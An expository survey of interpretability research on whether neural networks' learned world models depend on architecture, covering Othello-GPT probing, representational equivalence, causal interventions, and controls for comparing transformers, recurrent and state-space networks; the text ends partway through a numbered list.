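# How far learned world models depend on the architecture of the network that learns them

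## World models and the networks that learn them

A neural network's world model is its internal representation of the environment that its data comes from, such as the position on a game board when the network receives only a list of moves. The representation encodes the environment's state, meaning the facts at a given moment that determine what can happen next, and the network uses it to predict or to act. Researchers have found world models in networks that nobody designed to contain them, mainly in transformers, the type of network behind most large language models. The transformer is one of several architectures. A network's architecture is its fixed plan, as distinct from the weights that training adjusts, the data and the training objective. It is an open question how much the form of a learned world model depends on the architecture and how much on the world and the task.

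If a transformer and a recurrent network are trained on records of the same board game, without ever receiving a picture of the board, and predict legal moves equally well, do they represent the board in the same way, or at all? In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained five kinds of network on Othello, and the top prediction of each was a legal move roughly nine times in ten or better. Evidence from other tasks is mixed on whether networks that predict equally well also share a representation. In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), transformers and recurrent networks predicted random walks on a grid equally well, but only in the transformers did the walker's position form a separate stage of the computation. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), small recurrent networks closely reproduced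 the transformers' representation on a sequence made up of five independent processes.

### What counts as a world model

Researchers long used the term "world model" loosely. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, proposed a definition that experiments can test. The board game Othello illustrates it well. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips every opposing disc it encloses in a line.

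The definition starts from a world W (the games) and an observation function α, which turns the world into input data X (the list of moves so far). The network computes a function f from X to outputs Y (a score for each possible next move). Now cut the network somewhere in the middle. The first part, f₁, turns the input into internal values Z, and the second part, f₂, turns Z into the output. A world model is a space M, here the contents of the 64 squares, together with two functions that lead into it. One, φ, goes from the world to M: it amounts to looking at the board and writing down what lies on each square. The other, g, goes from the internal values to M. The condition is that for every state w of the world

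φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))).

In words, reading the board off the network's internals gives the same result as looking at the board. Real networks satisfy this only approximately.

Both φ and g must come from a class of simple functions that the experimenter fixes beforehand. Without this restriction, a sufficiently elaborate g could compute the board from the moves by itself, and its success would reveal little about the network. The usual choice for g is a linear function.

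Three further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" if no equally simple function leads from the raw input straight to M. Counts of which words occur near each other contain a rough linear map of geography, for example, so a language model that contains a similar map need not have learned it in this sense. A world model is "emergent" if no simple function recovers it from the output, which rules out networks whose task is to report the state. It is "causal" if some aspect of the output depends on it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg illustrate this last condition with a network that predicts the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Fixing that neuron at zero made the network produce negative text, and fixing it at one made it produce positive text.

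The definition concerns a system's internals, not its performance. A lookup table could predict tic-tac-toe positions perfectly without containing a model of the game in this sense. The definition also covers only the present state of the world, not the effects of actions.

In robotics and reinforcement learning (the training of agents through rewards), the same term has a different use. There a world model is a simulator that engineers train on purpose. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of that field, define it as a system that estimates

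p(next state, next observation, reward | current state, action).

The agent can then try out actions inside the simulator. Ha and Schmidhuber made the idea influential in 2018 by training agents entirely within such generated environments, and later systems of this kind include Dreamer, MuZero and Genie. In the notation above, a simulator is the whole function f. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that a simulator does not necessarily contain a world model M. To find out whether it does, experimenters have to look inside it, as they do with a network that predicts game moves.

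### How each architecture carries the past

A network processes its input in successive layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called its activation for that input, and a world model would have to be encoded in these activations. A board position depends on the whole history of the game, so how an architecture makes earlier inputs available to later computation matters a good deal.

A transformer works on tokens, the units into which its designers divide the input; in the Othello experiments each move is one token. It keeps a separate vector for every token position. Each layer contains two blocks, an attention block and a small feed-forward network called an MLP, and both add their output to that vector:

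x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′).

The residual stream is a running sum. Because the blocks only add to it, later layers can use what earlier layers added. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg compare it to scratch paper on which several layers build up a world model while others already use it. Attention is the only block that moves information between positions. It forms weighted sums of vectors computed from the current token and all earlier ones, while a causal mask prevents access to later tokens. Attention can therefore access the third move of a game as directly at move fifty as at move four.

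A transformer does not follow a game of Othello in the obvious way, by updating the board after every move and flipping the captured discs. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) note in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that this recursive method would need as many layers as the game has moves, up to 60. The network they studied has eight layers, so it must compute the board some other way.

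For a recurrent network, updating step by step is the only mode of operation. It carries a single state vector h and computes a new one from the old one and the current input:

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ).

Everything the network retains of the past has to fit into h. The two common variants, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), add gates. A gate is a set of numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the current input and the previous state, that controls how much old content stays and how much new content enters. Because the function F is nonlinear, the same input can change the state in quite different ways depending on the previous state.

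State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, also carry one state forward, but under a tighter rule:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ.

In Mamba, the new state is a linear function of the old one: hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ, where xₜ is the current input. The matrices Aₜ and Bₜ depend on that input but not on the previous state. Aₜ is diagonal, so each number in the state fades or persists independently of the others. These restrictions allow training to process a long sequence in parallel, which an LSTM cannot do, but they also limit the updates that a single layer can perform.

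The U-Net, a network from image processing, is used in diffusion models to estimate the noise in a noisy image, and repeated passes produce a clean one. A video game simulator can generate the next frame this way if the network also receives recent frames and the player's action. The U-Net shrinks the image in stages to a coarse grid, the bottleneck, and then enlarges it again. Skip connections carry fine detail directly from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) reports that in DIAMOND, one such simulator, information about the state of the game is concentrated at the bottleneck. The paper's explanation, still only a hypothesis, is that the skip connections carry everything else, so the bottleneck does not have to.

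A network's architecture also affects where an experimenter has to look for a world model. In a recurrent or state-space network, the natural place is the state carried from one step to the next. In a transformer, the full counterpart of that state is the set of activations at all positions of a layer, although most experiments read only the activations at the latest token.

### Othello-GPT and the linear probe

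The experiment that made this line of work popular used only a transformer. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network with 512-dimensional activations to continue Othello games. Each of its 60 tokens stood for a square where a player can place a disc. The network had no information about the rules or about which squares are adjacent. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, against 93.29% before training. Memorization of the training games cannot explain this, because a second network, trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, still erred in only 0.02% of cases on test games that included that opening.

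To find out whether the network represents the board, Li and colleagues used probes. A probe is a small classifier that an experimenter trains on the activations of a finished network, whose weights stay as they are. A linear probe for one square multiplies the activation vector by a matrix and turns the result into three probabilities:

p(x) = softmax(Wx).

The matrix W has 512 × 3 entries, and the three probabilities stand for black, white and empty. Training adjusts only W. If the probe then gives correct answers on games it was not trained on, the activations encode that square's contents in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

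Linear probes did badly with these labels. Their error never fell below 20%, and it was only a few points higher, between 26.7% and 28.9%, on a network with random weights. Li and colleagues then tried a nonlinear probe, a two-layer network. Its error at the seventh layer was 26.2% on the random network and 1.7% on the trained one. The comparison is essential because even a random network preserves some information about which moves it received. Training had evidently added to that information, and Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represents the board, but in an essentially nonlinear form.

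A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so Li and colleagues also intervened on the network. Partway through the computation, they altered the activations until the probe's output changed for one square. They then ran the rest of the computation and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move predicted and each legal move omitted as an error. In 1,000 test cases, the average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. On positions that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network therefore uses the board representation to predict moves, which makes the representation causal under the later definition.

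### "Mine" and "yours"

Less than a year later, Nanda and colleagues overturned the conclusion about nonlinearity by changing only the probes' labels. They trained linear probes on the same network to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of whether it was black or white. These probes were 99.6% accurate. Linear probes trained with black and white labels had reached only 75%, not far above the 61.8% obtained by always guessing the most frequent content of each square at that point in the game.

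The players alternate, so a disc that counts as "mine" is black on black's turns and white on white's. To get from "mine" to "black", a probe has to combine the ownership of the disc with whose turn it is. Because a change of turn reverses which color "mine" refers to, no single weighted sum of the two facts can do this conversion, but a two-layer probe can, which is why the nonlinear probes had succeeded.

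Other evidence indicates that the network computes in these terms. Some of its attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) draw only on the moves of the player whose turn it is, and others only on the opponent's. Interventions also became much simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding the probe's "mine" direction to the residual stream at each layer. This left 0.10 errors on average, about as few as the earlier method. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc, with 0.02 errors. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) later reported 99.4% accuracy for the relabelled probe on a port of the same network.

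Whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the move list, as Li and colleagues had already noted, so occupancy does not count as "learned" under the 2025 definition. A probe distinguishes empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy directly after the first attention block, before the first MLP. Disc ownership takes longer to appear because it depends on the whole chain of captures, and the full board becomes readable with 99% accuracy only about halfway through the network.

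The board representation also does not account for everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move onward, the correct set of legal moves often appears in an earlier layer than the correct board. They suspect that the network has a second method for the end of the game that needs less computation, since few squares are left and most are playable. Interventions on the board representation still changed the predictions at that stage, so the two methods seem to operate at the same time.

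Both Othello studies examined only transformers, as did *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025), which extended the work to seven language models. The relabelling nonetheless matters for any comparison between architectures. The two descriptions of the board contain the same information, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other, yet the linear probe fails on the first and succeeds on the second. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, and give the example of a neuron that encodes the square of the distance between two objects. Someone looking for distance will call this representation nonlinear, while someone thinking of Newton's law of gravitation, which uses the squared distance, will call it linear.

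Suppose a recurrent network trained on the same games stored the discs by absolute colour, while the transformer stored them as "mine" and "yours". A linear probe for black and white would recover the board only from the recurrent network, and a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" would recover it only from the transformer. An experimenter who used just one of these probes could wrongly report that only one of the two architectures learns a world model.

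## Trivial and substantive dependence on architecture

The two imagined Othello networks, one storing discs by colour and the other by owner, represent the same board. Before comparing real networks, an experimenter has to decide whether such a difference matters. A dependence on architecture is trivial if a change of coordinates removes it without losing any distinction between states or altering what the network does with them. It is substantive if the networks distinguish different states, relate the states to one another differently, or differ in what they can do with them, though some cases are hard to classify.

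### What the experiment holds fixed

To test for dependence on architecture, researchers can train, say, transformers and LSTMs on the same data with the same objective until they predict equally well, and then measure how far their representations differ. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out that two networks with different outputs must have dissimilar representations at some layer, unless the final layer alone explains the difference. This is why performance has to match, though networks with similar outputs can still have dissimilar representations.

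Two transformers trained on the same data will also differ somewhat if they start from different random weights. This seed baseline sets the bar. Let d be some measure of difference, A and A′ two networks of one architecture with different seeds, and B and B′ two networks of another. Evidence of dependence on architecture requires that, over many seeds,

d(A, B) > d(A, A′) and d(A, B) > d(B, B′).

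The similarity measure also needs to be checked. *Graph-Based Similarity of Neural Network Representations* (2021) describes a test that compares two networks with the same architecture and training data but different initial weights. The similarity score should be highest between corresponding layers. A score that cannot match the fourth layers of two such transformers is unlikely to be informative about a transformer and an LSTM.

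In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) used a similar baseline to test whether two models solve a task by the same algorithm. They recorded whether a model's representation was closer to that of a variant running the same algorithm or to that of a rival model, then repeated the comparison with the model and rival swapped. The resulting score, called congruity, is near 1 if the variant is closer about half the time, as expected when all of them run the same algorithm, and 0 if the variant is always closer.

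To calibrate the method, Sun and Toneva hand-coded six transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They then generated 100 variants of each, with different layouts and weights, all more than 96% accurate. Average congruity was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups, so comparing representations revealed a difference that accuracy did not. But all the models were transformers, so the experiment does not show how a recurrent network would compare.

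Philosophers have asked a related question about which structures any mind must have. Evans (2022), in *The Apperception Engine*, reads the first half of Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* as the specification of a cognitive architecture, describing what any physical system must do to make sense of its sensory input. Space, time and Kant's basic concepts would then belong to every such system, whatever its input. Negarestani, in *An Outside View of Ourselves as a Toy Model AGI*, separates the conditions necessary for any mind from contingent structures that also shape experience, such as the human nervous system or a natural language. On this view, an artificial general intelligence should match human capacities in function but differ in structure. Evans and Negarestani both distinguish necessary from contingent structure by argument, whereas researchers studying neural networks can vary the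 structure and observe the effects.

### Five positions and a ladder of equivalences

Consider an agent that steps left or right along a line of five positions, with a wall at either end. A network receives only the list of moves from a known start and predicts which moves are possible next. It could encode the agent's position in several ways:

- Code (a) has five indicators, one for each position. At position 2 they are (0, 1, 0, 0, 0).
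- Code (b) is a single number x from 1 to 5.
- Code (c) records only whether the agent is at the left edge, in the middle or at the right edge.

A weighted sum turns (a) into (b):

x = a₁ + 2a₂ + 3a₃ + 4a₄ + 5a₅.

The way back is nonlinear but short:

aₖ = max(0, 1 − |x − k|).

Codes (a) and (b) therefore hold the same information. In code (c), positions 2, 3 and 4 all become "middle", and no function can separate them again.

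Standards for agreement between two codes can be ranked by strictness. The first three below come from the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, who write a representation as a matrix R with one row per input and one column per neuron.

| Equivalence | Relation between the codes | What stays the same | Example on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered neurons | R′ = RP, where P is a permutation matrix | The values of each neuron | (a), and (a) with its indicators in reverse order |
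| Rotation | R′ = RQ, where QᵀQ = I | Distances and angles between activations | (a), and (a) with each indicator spread over several neurons |
| Invertible linear map | R′ = RA, where A is invertible | Whatever a linear probe can read | (a), and (a) with the indicator for position 3 multiplied by ten |
| Invertible nonlinear map | Any one-to-one function | The information, but not its format | (a) and (b) |
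| Same partition of histories | Both codes group the move lists alike | Which move lists lead to the same position | (b), and (b) with an added count of the moves so far |
| Same causal role | Matching changes to the codes have matching effects | The effect of interventions on the output | (a) and (b), if writing in "position 5" makes either network rule out a step to the right |

If two codes contain only the agent's position, they partition histories in the same way exactly when a one-to-one function relates them. Real activations also contain traces of how the agent reached that position, which a comparison of partitions ignores. Having the same causal role is a further requirement, because two networks can group histories identically while only one of them uses the grouping.

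Neuron order is trivial, since the numbering of neurons is arbitrary. Rotations are usually trivial too, and there is a good argument for extending this to all invertible linear maps. The next layer multiplies the activations by a weight matrix W. If the activations change from R to RA, the weights A⁻¹W give the old result:

(RA)(A⁻¹W) = RW.

A different partition is a substantive difference. A network that holds only code (c) can still predict which moves are possible now, because only the edges restrict them. It cannot predict whether a step to the right will bring the agent to the wall, since this happens from position 4 but not from 2 or 3. A recurrent network therefore cannot carry (c) alone from one step to the next, because "middle" followed by a step to the right does not determine the new code. A transformer has access to the whole move list at every token, so it could in principle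 compute (c) afresh each time and hold nothing finer in its last layer. The two architectures could then predict possible moves equally well but differ in which states they distinguish where an experimenter would look.

### Format and the power of the reader

Codes (a) and (b) are the borderline case. Suppose a downstream linear classifier has to distinguish odd positions from even ones. With code (a), the weights (1, 0, 1, 0, 1) give 1 for odd positions and 0 for even ones. With code (b), the classifier can only compare wx + c with a threshold, which cuts the line once, but odd and even positions alternate along it. The best threshold is right for three of the five positions, no better than always guessing "odd".

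Whether this difference is trivial depends on what reads the code. If (b) sits in the last layer and the output is a linear function of that layer, the network cannot report odd or even correctly, although the information is there. If one more nonlinear layer follows, the network can convert (b) into (a) with a little extra computation. Similarly, a two-layer probe can convert the colour and owner codes in Othello into each other, but a linear probe cannot. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes linear readability as a decent heuristic for what a downstream system can easily use. Linear maps in neuroscience are usually justified in the same way. However, the heuristic rests on an assumption about what is likely to read the code, and an experimenter's probe may not have the same power as the next layer of the network.

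The codes also relate the positions differently. In (a), every pair of positions is equally far apart. In (b), position 1 is four times as far from position 5 as from position 2, just as it is on the line. If the line gains a sixth position, its obvious value in (b) is 6, while (a) needs a new indicator. However, (a) can express uncertainty. If the agent is equally likely to be at either end, averaging the codes for the two ends gives (½, 0, 0, 0, ½) in (a) but 3 in (b), which is also the code for the middle position. The two codes are equivalent for the five known positions but may not be once new positions or uncertain states are included.

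### Disagreement over the rungs

Researchers disagree even about whether similarity scores should ignore invertible linear maps. As Klabunde and colleagues recount, Raghu and colleagues thought they should, because a following linear layer can undo such a map. Kornblith and colleagues objected that these maps affect training, and that ignoring them can make all representations look alike. Their theorem in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) covers two representations, X and Y, of n inputs by p neurons. If both have rank n, which requires p ≥ n, then some invertible matrix A satisfies XA = Y. A score that ignores all invertible linear maps must therefore treat X and Y as equivalent.

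For example, if each of the five positions on the line is assigned a random vector of five numbers, the vectors will almost certainly be linearly independent, and some matrix will then turn them into the indicators of code (a). With only five inputs, the linear standard therefore cannot distinguish a designed code from noise. A linear probe trained and tested on the same five positions would have the same problem. Testing many more inputs than there are neurons avoids it.

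Kornblith and colleagues preferred a stricter standard, which ignores rotations and uniform changes of scale but counts uneven stretching as a difference. They proposed the score CKA to meet it. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) likewise treats representations as equivalent if they differ only by rotation and overall scale. The measures in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) also change under uneven stretching, because stretching can alter which of two inputs is nearer to a third. By this standard, multiplying one indicator of code (a) by ten makes a real difference, even though a linear probe could read the position exactly as before.

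For some purposes, even rotation changes too much. Klabunde and colleagues mention word representations in which each axis runs between opposites such as "bright" and "dark", so a rotation would destroy the axes' meaning. The right rung depends on the question. Format and even individual neurons may matter to someone who asks whether a monitoring tool built for one architecture will work on another, but someone who asks whether both architectures track the same world can disregard them.

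### Equivalence under observation and under intervention

Two networks are equivalent under observation if their codes agree about the state on every input. They are equivalent under intervention if changing the codes also has matching effects on what follows. Networks can be equivalent under observation without being equivalent under intervention, so comparing their codes on ordinary inputs cannot establish the latter.

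Geiger and colleagues describe two small circuits that show the difference. Each takes four binary inputs and reports whether the pair A₁, A₂ stands in the same relation as the pair A₃, A₄, where the relation is either "equal" or "unequal". Write [P] for 1 if P is true and 0 if it is false. One circuit, M, works in two steps:

B₁ = [A₁ = A₂], B₂ = [A₃ = A₄], output = [B₁ = B₂].

The other circuit, M*, also computes D₁ = [A₁ = A₂], but it computes its output, D₂, directly from all four inputs. The two circuits give the same output for all sixteen combinations of inputs. Each circuit's inner values also determine the other's, since B₁ = D₁ and B₂ = [D₁ = D₂]. A probe would find the comparison of A₁ with A₂ in both circuits. Yet flipping B₁ reverses the output of M, while flipping D₁ doesn't change the output of M*, because M* computes D₂ without using D₁. To imitate the flip of B₁, an experimenter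 would have to replace the functions that compute D₁ and D₂ in M*.

Intervening only on the inputs would not expose this. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, notes that distinct internal mechanisms can agree under every intervention on observable variables. M and M* are an example. Experimenters therefore use interchange interventions, in which they copy some of the network's internal values from a run on one input into a run on another, then compare the new output with the one the hypothesis predicts. On the line, they could copy the position code from a history that ends at position 5 into one that ends at position 2. If the network uses the code, it should now predict that a step to the right is impossible. The same experiment works for codes (a) and (b), so it can be used to compare networks whose formats differ.

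*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that agreement under corresponding interventions does not reveal where in a network each variable sits. Locating the variables requires explicitly assigning them to separate blocks of neurons. A transformer might spread the agent's position over the activations at several tokens, while an LSTM holds it in a single state vector. The position could play the same causal role in both networks despite the different locations, so researchers who report a dependence on architecture would need to say whether they mean causal role or location.

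### When similarity is trivial

It is as easy to mistake a difference in the world model for a difference of format as the reverse. To find a variable that is spread over many neurons, experimenters usually first convert the activations into new coordinates with a one-to-one function, called the alignment map. They perform the interchange in those coordinates and convert back. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of outputs that match those of the hypothesised algorithm.

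Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the alignment map can be any one-to-one function, a map with perfect accuracy exists for any algorithm that solves the task and any network that meets five conditions. The possible inputs must be countable. Every layer must retain enough information to tell all inputs apart, and for each output, every layer must have some possible activations that produce it. The network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and it must solve the task. Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable in practice and prove that, with unlimited numerical precision, transformers with random weights almost surely retain enough information at every layer to tell all inputs apart.

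The map can succeed by computing the position itself. If a network on the line merely stores the list of moves, a sufficiently complex map could add up the moves, allow for the walls and output the result as the network's position variable. It could do the same for an LSTM, a transformer or an untrained network, so all of them would seem to contain the same world model.

Sutter and colleagues tested this with an equality task like the one M and M* solve, but with vectors as inputs. In a trained three-layer network, linear maps worked well in the early layers and much worse in the third, whereas nonlinear maps gave near-perfect accuracy in every layer for the algorithm that compares both pairs. The most complex map still exceeded 80% accuracy when the network's weights were random. They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences in which one person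 gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. Nonlinear maps aligned a simple algorithm for this task perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map reached near-perfect accuracy from the start. The accuracy of linear maps stayed much closer to the model's performance.

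Restricting experimenters to linear maps avoids this result but can make them miss variables that a network does represent. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat a sequence, in which the direction of a vector encodes a symbol and its magnitude encodes the symbol's place in the sequence. An experimenter using only linear maps could wrongly conclude that the network lacks such a variable. The dilemma of the title is that a linear restriction may exclude real representations, but without any restriction every network passes. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose a restriction in between.

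The philosophers Putnam and Searle raised an earlier version of this problem. They argued that, on a naive account of computation, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as a stronger version of that argument and largely accept it. In their view, a network can implement an algorithm in a minimal sense even under a very contrived map, because the map still lets an experimenter control the network. But such a map explains little. A good explanation should predict what the network does with new inputs, and a map unrelated to how the network works is unlikely to help with that.

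One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. Accuracy was low when the names in the test sentences did not occur in the data used to fit the map. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will generalise. In the equality task, nonlinear maps also stayed at about 50% accuracy for an algorithm that merely copies the first input. Testing on new inputs and comparing against the untrained baseline therefore remove much of the danger, but they do not give a general rule for how complex a map may be.

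Linear maps can mislead as well. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects. An added neuron encodes the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so the model's behaviour does not change. A linear map can still combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb. Swapping the combined variable then makes the verb's number follow the subject's gender, even though the model contains no such rule.

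They found the same effect in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. A map only slightly more flexible than a rotation seemed to locate the variable that carries a one from the units to the tens, and interventions on it changed the tens digit as predicted. But when they deleted the two dimensions the map had found, accuracy fell only to 98.8%. This small drop is strong evidence that the map had joined two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes sums with a carry from sums without, and one that changes the answer by ten. It does not prove that the model never used those dimensions, because language models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts.

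## Probing different architectures on equal terms

Comparing architectures with probes takes more controls than probing a single network. Suppose that a linear probe reads the state of a game correctly 95% of the time from a transformer and 80% of the time from an LSTM. The transformer may have the better world model, or its activation vectors may have more dimensions, giving the probe more inputs. The probe might also reach 90% on a transformer with random weights. Or the experimenter could have read the two networks at points in the computation that do not correspond.

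### What an architecture provides before training

Some architectures make useful information easy to read even with random weights. The first Othello study measured this effect only for a transformer. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (Wheeler, Kuchera and colleagues, 2026) compared it in two architectures. Its networks classify single events rather than tracking a state over time, but the random-weight baseline works the same way.

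The data came from two time projection chambers (TPCs), gas-filled detectors that record the path of a charged particle as a cloud of points, each with three coordinates and an electric charge. Some tasks were to tell particles and their energies apart, and others to count the tracks in an event. Two kinds of encoder, a ResNet and a PointNet-style network, turned each event into a vector of 512 numbers. The ResNet is a convolutional network that combines neighbouring points in successive layers. The PointNet-style network applies the same small network to every point separately, then keeps the largest value of each feature across all points.

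Wheeler and colleagues froze the encoders, either with random weights or after training on a simple two-class task, and fitted linear classifiers to their outputs. They scored the classifiers by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives every class equal weight. The trained encoders in this table learned from data from the same detector.

| Task | Always guessing the most frequent class | Random ResNet | Trained ResNet | Random PointNet | Trained PointNet |
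|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium-20 decays, 3 classes | 0.235 | 0.884 | 0.973 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Magnesium-21 decays, 3 classes | 0.240 | 0.799 | 0.925 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| Oxygen-16 tracks, 3 classes | 0.217 | 0.511 | 0.626 | 0.758 | 0.794 |
| Boron-10 tracks, 2 classes | 0.341 | 0.515 | 0.626 | 0.872 | 0.899 |

There were 16 combinations of architecture, training task and test task, including those where the encoder had learned from the other detector. In all 16, the linear probe's score rose more between the constant guess and a random encoder than between the random encoder and a trained one.

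The untrained PointNet also beat the trained ResNet on every task, although it has 84,000 parameters and the ResNet has 21.4 million. The gap between the two architectures was larger before training than after on all four tasks, so comparing only the trained encoders could wrongly suggest that PointNet had learned more. PointNet may have had an advantage before training because the maximum of many random functions of position preserves how far a track extends, and the physicists had labelled the magnesium events partly by track length.

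The count of 16 depends on the score, however. On the boron task, a constant guess is right for 51.7% of events, but its macro-F1 is only 0.341 because it gets every event in one of the two classes wrong. The linear probe on the random ResNet is right for 52.1% of events, so by accuracy that encoder provided almost nothing before training. Across all 16 combinations, the random weights contribute more to accuracy than training does in 14.

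### Five architectures and three tasks

Jiang (2026), in *Task Structure Reverses Layerwise State Encoding in Sequence Models*, probed five architectures that have to keep track of a changing state. A revised version of the paper, *Refit the Probe*, corrects several measurements and gives up the original explanation of the results. The networks were transformers, LSTMs, GRUs, Mamba and its successor Mamba-2, each with four layers, and they learned three tasks:

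- Parity: the input is a string of zeros and ones, and the network reports at every position whether the number of ones so far is odd.
- S3: each token either swaps the first two of three objects or rotates all three, and the network reports which of the six possible orders they are now in.
- Dyck: the input is a string of brackets of two types, and the network reports how many are currently open, up to ten.

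All networks were trained on 40-token strings. What a probe can decode from them is a separate question from how well they handle longer strings and from the theoretical results about Parity and S3.

At an activation width of 128, the transformer and both Mambas have about 830,000 parameters, but the LSTM has 530,000 and the GRU 398,000. Jiang also trained recurrent networks with about 828,000 parameters by widening the LSTM to 160 and the GRU to 185. The extra width gives a probe more numbers to read, so at a fixed depth an experimenter has to choose between matching parameter count and matching width. Another variant added gates to the transformer and kept its size roughly constant by shrinking the feed-forward networks from 512 units to 384. The first version of the paper treated this as a test of gating alone. The revision notes that the feed-forward networks had changed too, so the result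 could not be attributed to the gates.

Parameter counts did not explain the differences in performance. On Dyck strings of 120 tokens, the small GRU beat a Mamba twice its size by more than 21 percentage points.

Another control is needed because a flexible probe may compute the labels itself instead of reading them from the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang trained a second probe on arbitrary labels. The difference between the two accuracies, called selectivity, measures how much of the score depends on the real labels. Jiang's version gives one string the whole sequence of correct labels from another, so the labels remain as frequent at each position but no longer fit the input. Probes trained on these labels did no better than a guess based on position alone, which is right 50.0% of the time on Parity, 17.7% on S3 and 24.2% on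 Dyck. Probes trained on the real labels reached between 94% and 100% at their best layers.

The tasks also have different numbers of possible answers, so equal accuracies do not mean the same thing. Jiang therefore rescales an accuracy a by the accuracy c of uniform guessing:

ã = (a − c) / (1 − c),

where c is 1/2 for Parity, 1/6 for S3 and 1/11 for Dyck. The result is 0 for uniform guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. Even so, a Dyck probe that knows only the position in the string would score about 0.17, since strings tend to have few open brackets near their ends.

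### Reading and changing the same vector

To compare layers across architectures, an experimenter has to know which vector the software returns for each layer. Jiang compared Pythia, a family of transformer language models, with Mamba language models, using a common software library. The library records Pythia's activations before each block and Mamba's after each block, so the fifth entry in one list belongs to a different stage of processing than the fifth entry in the other. Jiang aligned the lists by finding the entry that holds only the embeddings, the vectors that represent single tokens before any block has processed them. A probe cannot recover a string's history from the embeddings, and it answered a two-way question about earlier brackets correctly only 49.6% of the time, which is about chance.

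Interventions can also go wrong when activations are rescaled. The library returns the activations from Pythia's last block after a normalisation step has rescaled them, but an intervention on that block changes them before that step. A direction found in one of these vectors need not have the same meaning in the other. A similar error can occur when an experimenter rescales the features to make a probe easier to train. If the probe's weights are w and the original features have standard deviations σ, the direction to delete is w/σ, taken entry by entry, rather than w.

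These details changed a finding about architecture. Jiang fine-tuned two pretrained models of similar size, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, on the three tasks and deleted the direction that the probe used. In the first version, deleting it in Pythia's middle layers lowered accuracy on Dyck by about 81 percentage points. Deleting it in Mamba's last layers, where the probe worked best, lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 points, so the transformer seemed to have a bottleneck that Mamba lacked.

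In both models, the revision probes the residual stream after each block and changes that same vector. The largest loss, as a share of the accuracy above chance, is now 30% for Pythia, at the eighth of 12 blocks, and 46% for Mamba, at the twentieth of 24. Jiang attributes the earlier finding about Mamba to deleting a direction from a vector the probe had not been trained on. Mamba's larger loss is no evidence for the opposite conclusion, because the 16-point difference is smaller than the standard deviation across four seeds, which is about 19 points for each model.

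### Why deleting one direction does not delete the information

Even with the right vector, deleting a probe's direction may leave the state readable. The operation removes from each activation vector h its component along a direction w of length 1:

h′ = h − (h · w)w.

A network might encode parity in two coordinates, with (1, 2) for odd and (−1, −2) for even. A probe that adds the coordinates is always right, since the sum is 3 for odd and −3 for even. Its direction is w = (1, 1)/√2. Removing this direction from the codes turns them into (−½, ½) and (½, −½), which both sum to zero, so the old probe can no longer distinguish them. But a new probe that subtracts the first coordinate from the second gives 1 for odd and −1 for even, so it is perfectly accurate.

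The effect on behaviour depends on what the rest of the network uses. The network still answers correctly if the next layer uses the sign of the second coordinate, but every answer flips if it uses the sign of the first, even though no information was lost. A drop in accuracy therefore does not prove that the experimenter erased the state, nor does steady accuracy prove that the network ignores it. The revised title recommends refitting the probe for this reason. The state often survived the deletion in the trained networks too.

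Iterative nullspace projection repeats the deletion until no linear probe can read the state:

1. Fit a linear probe to the activations.
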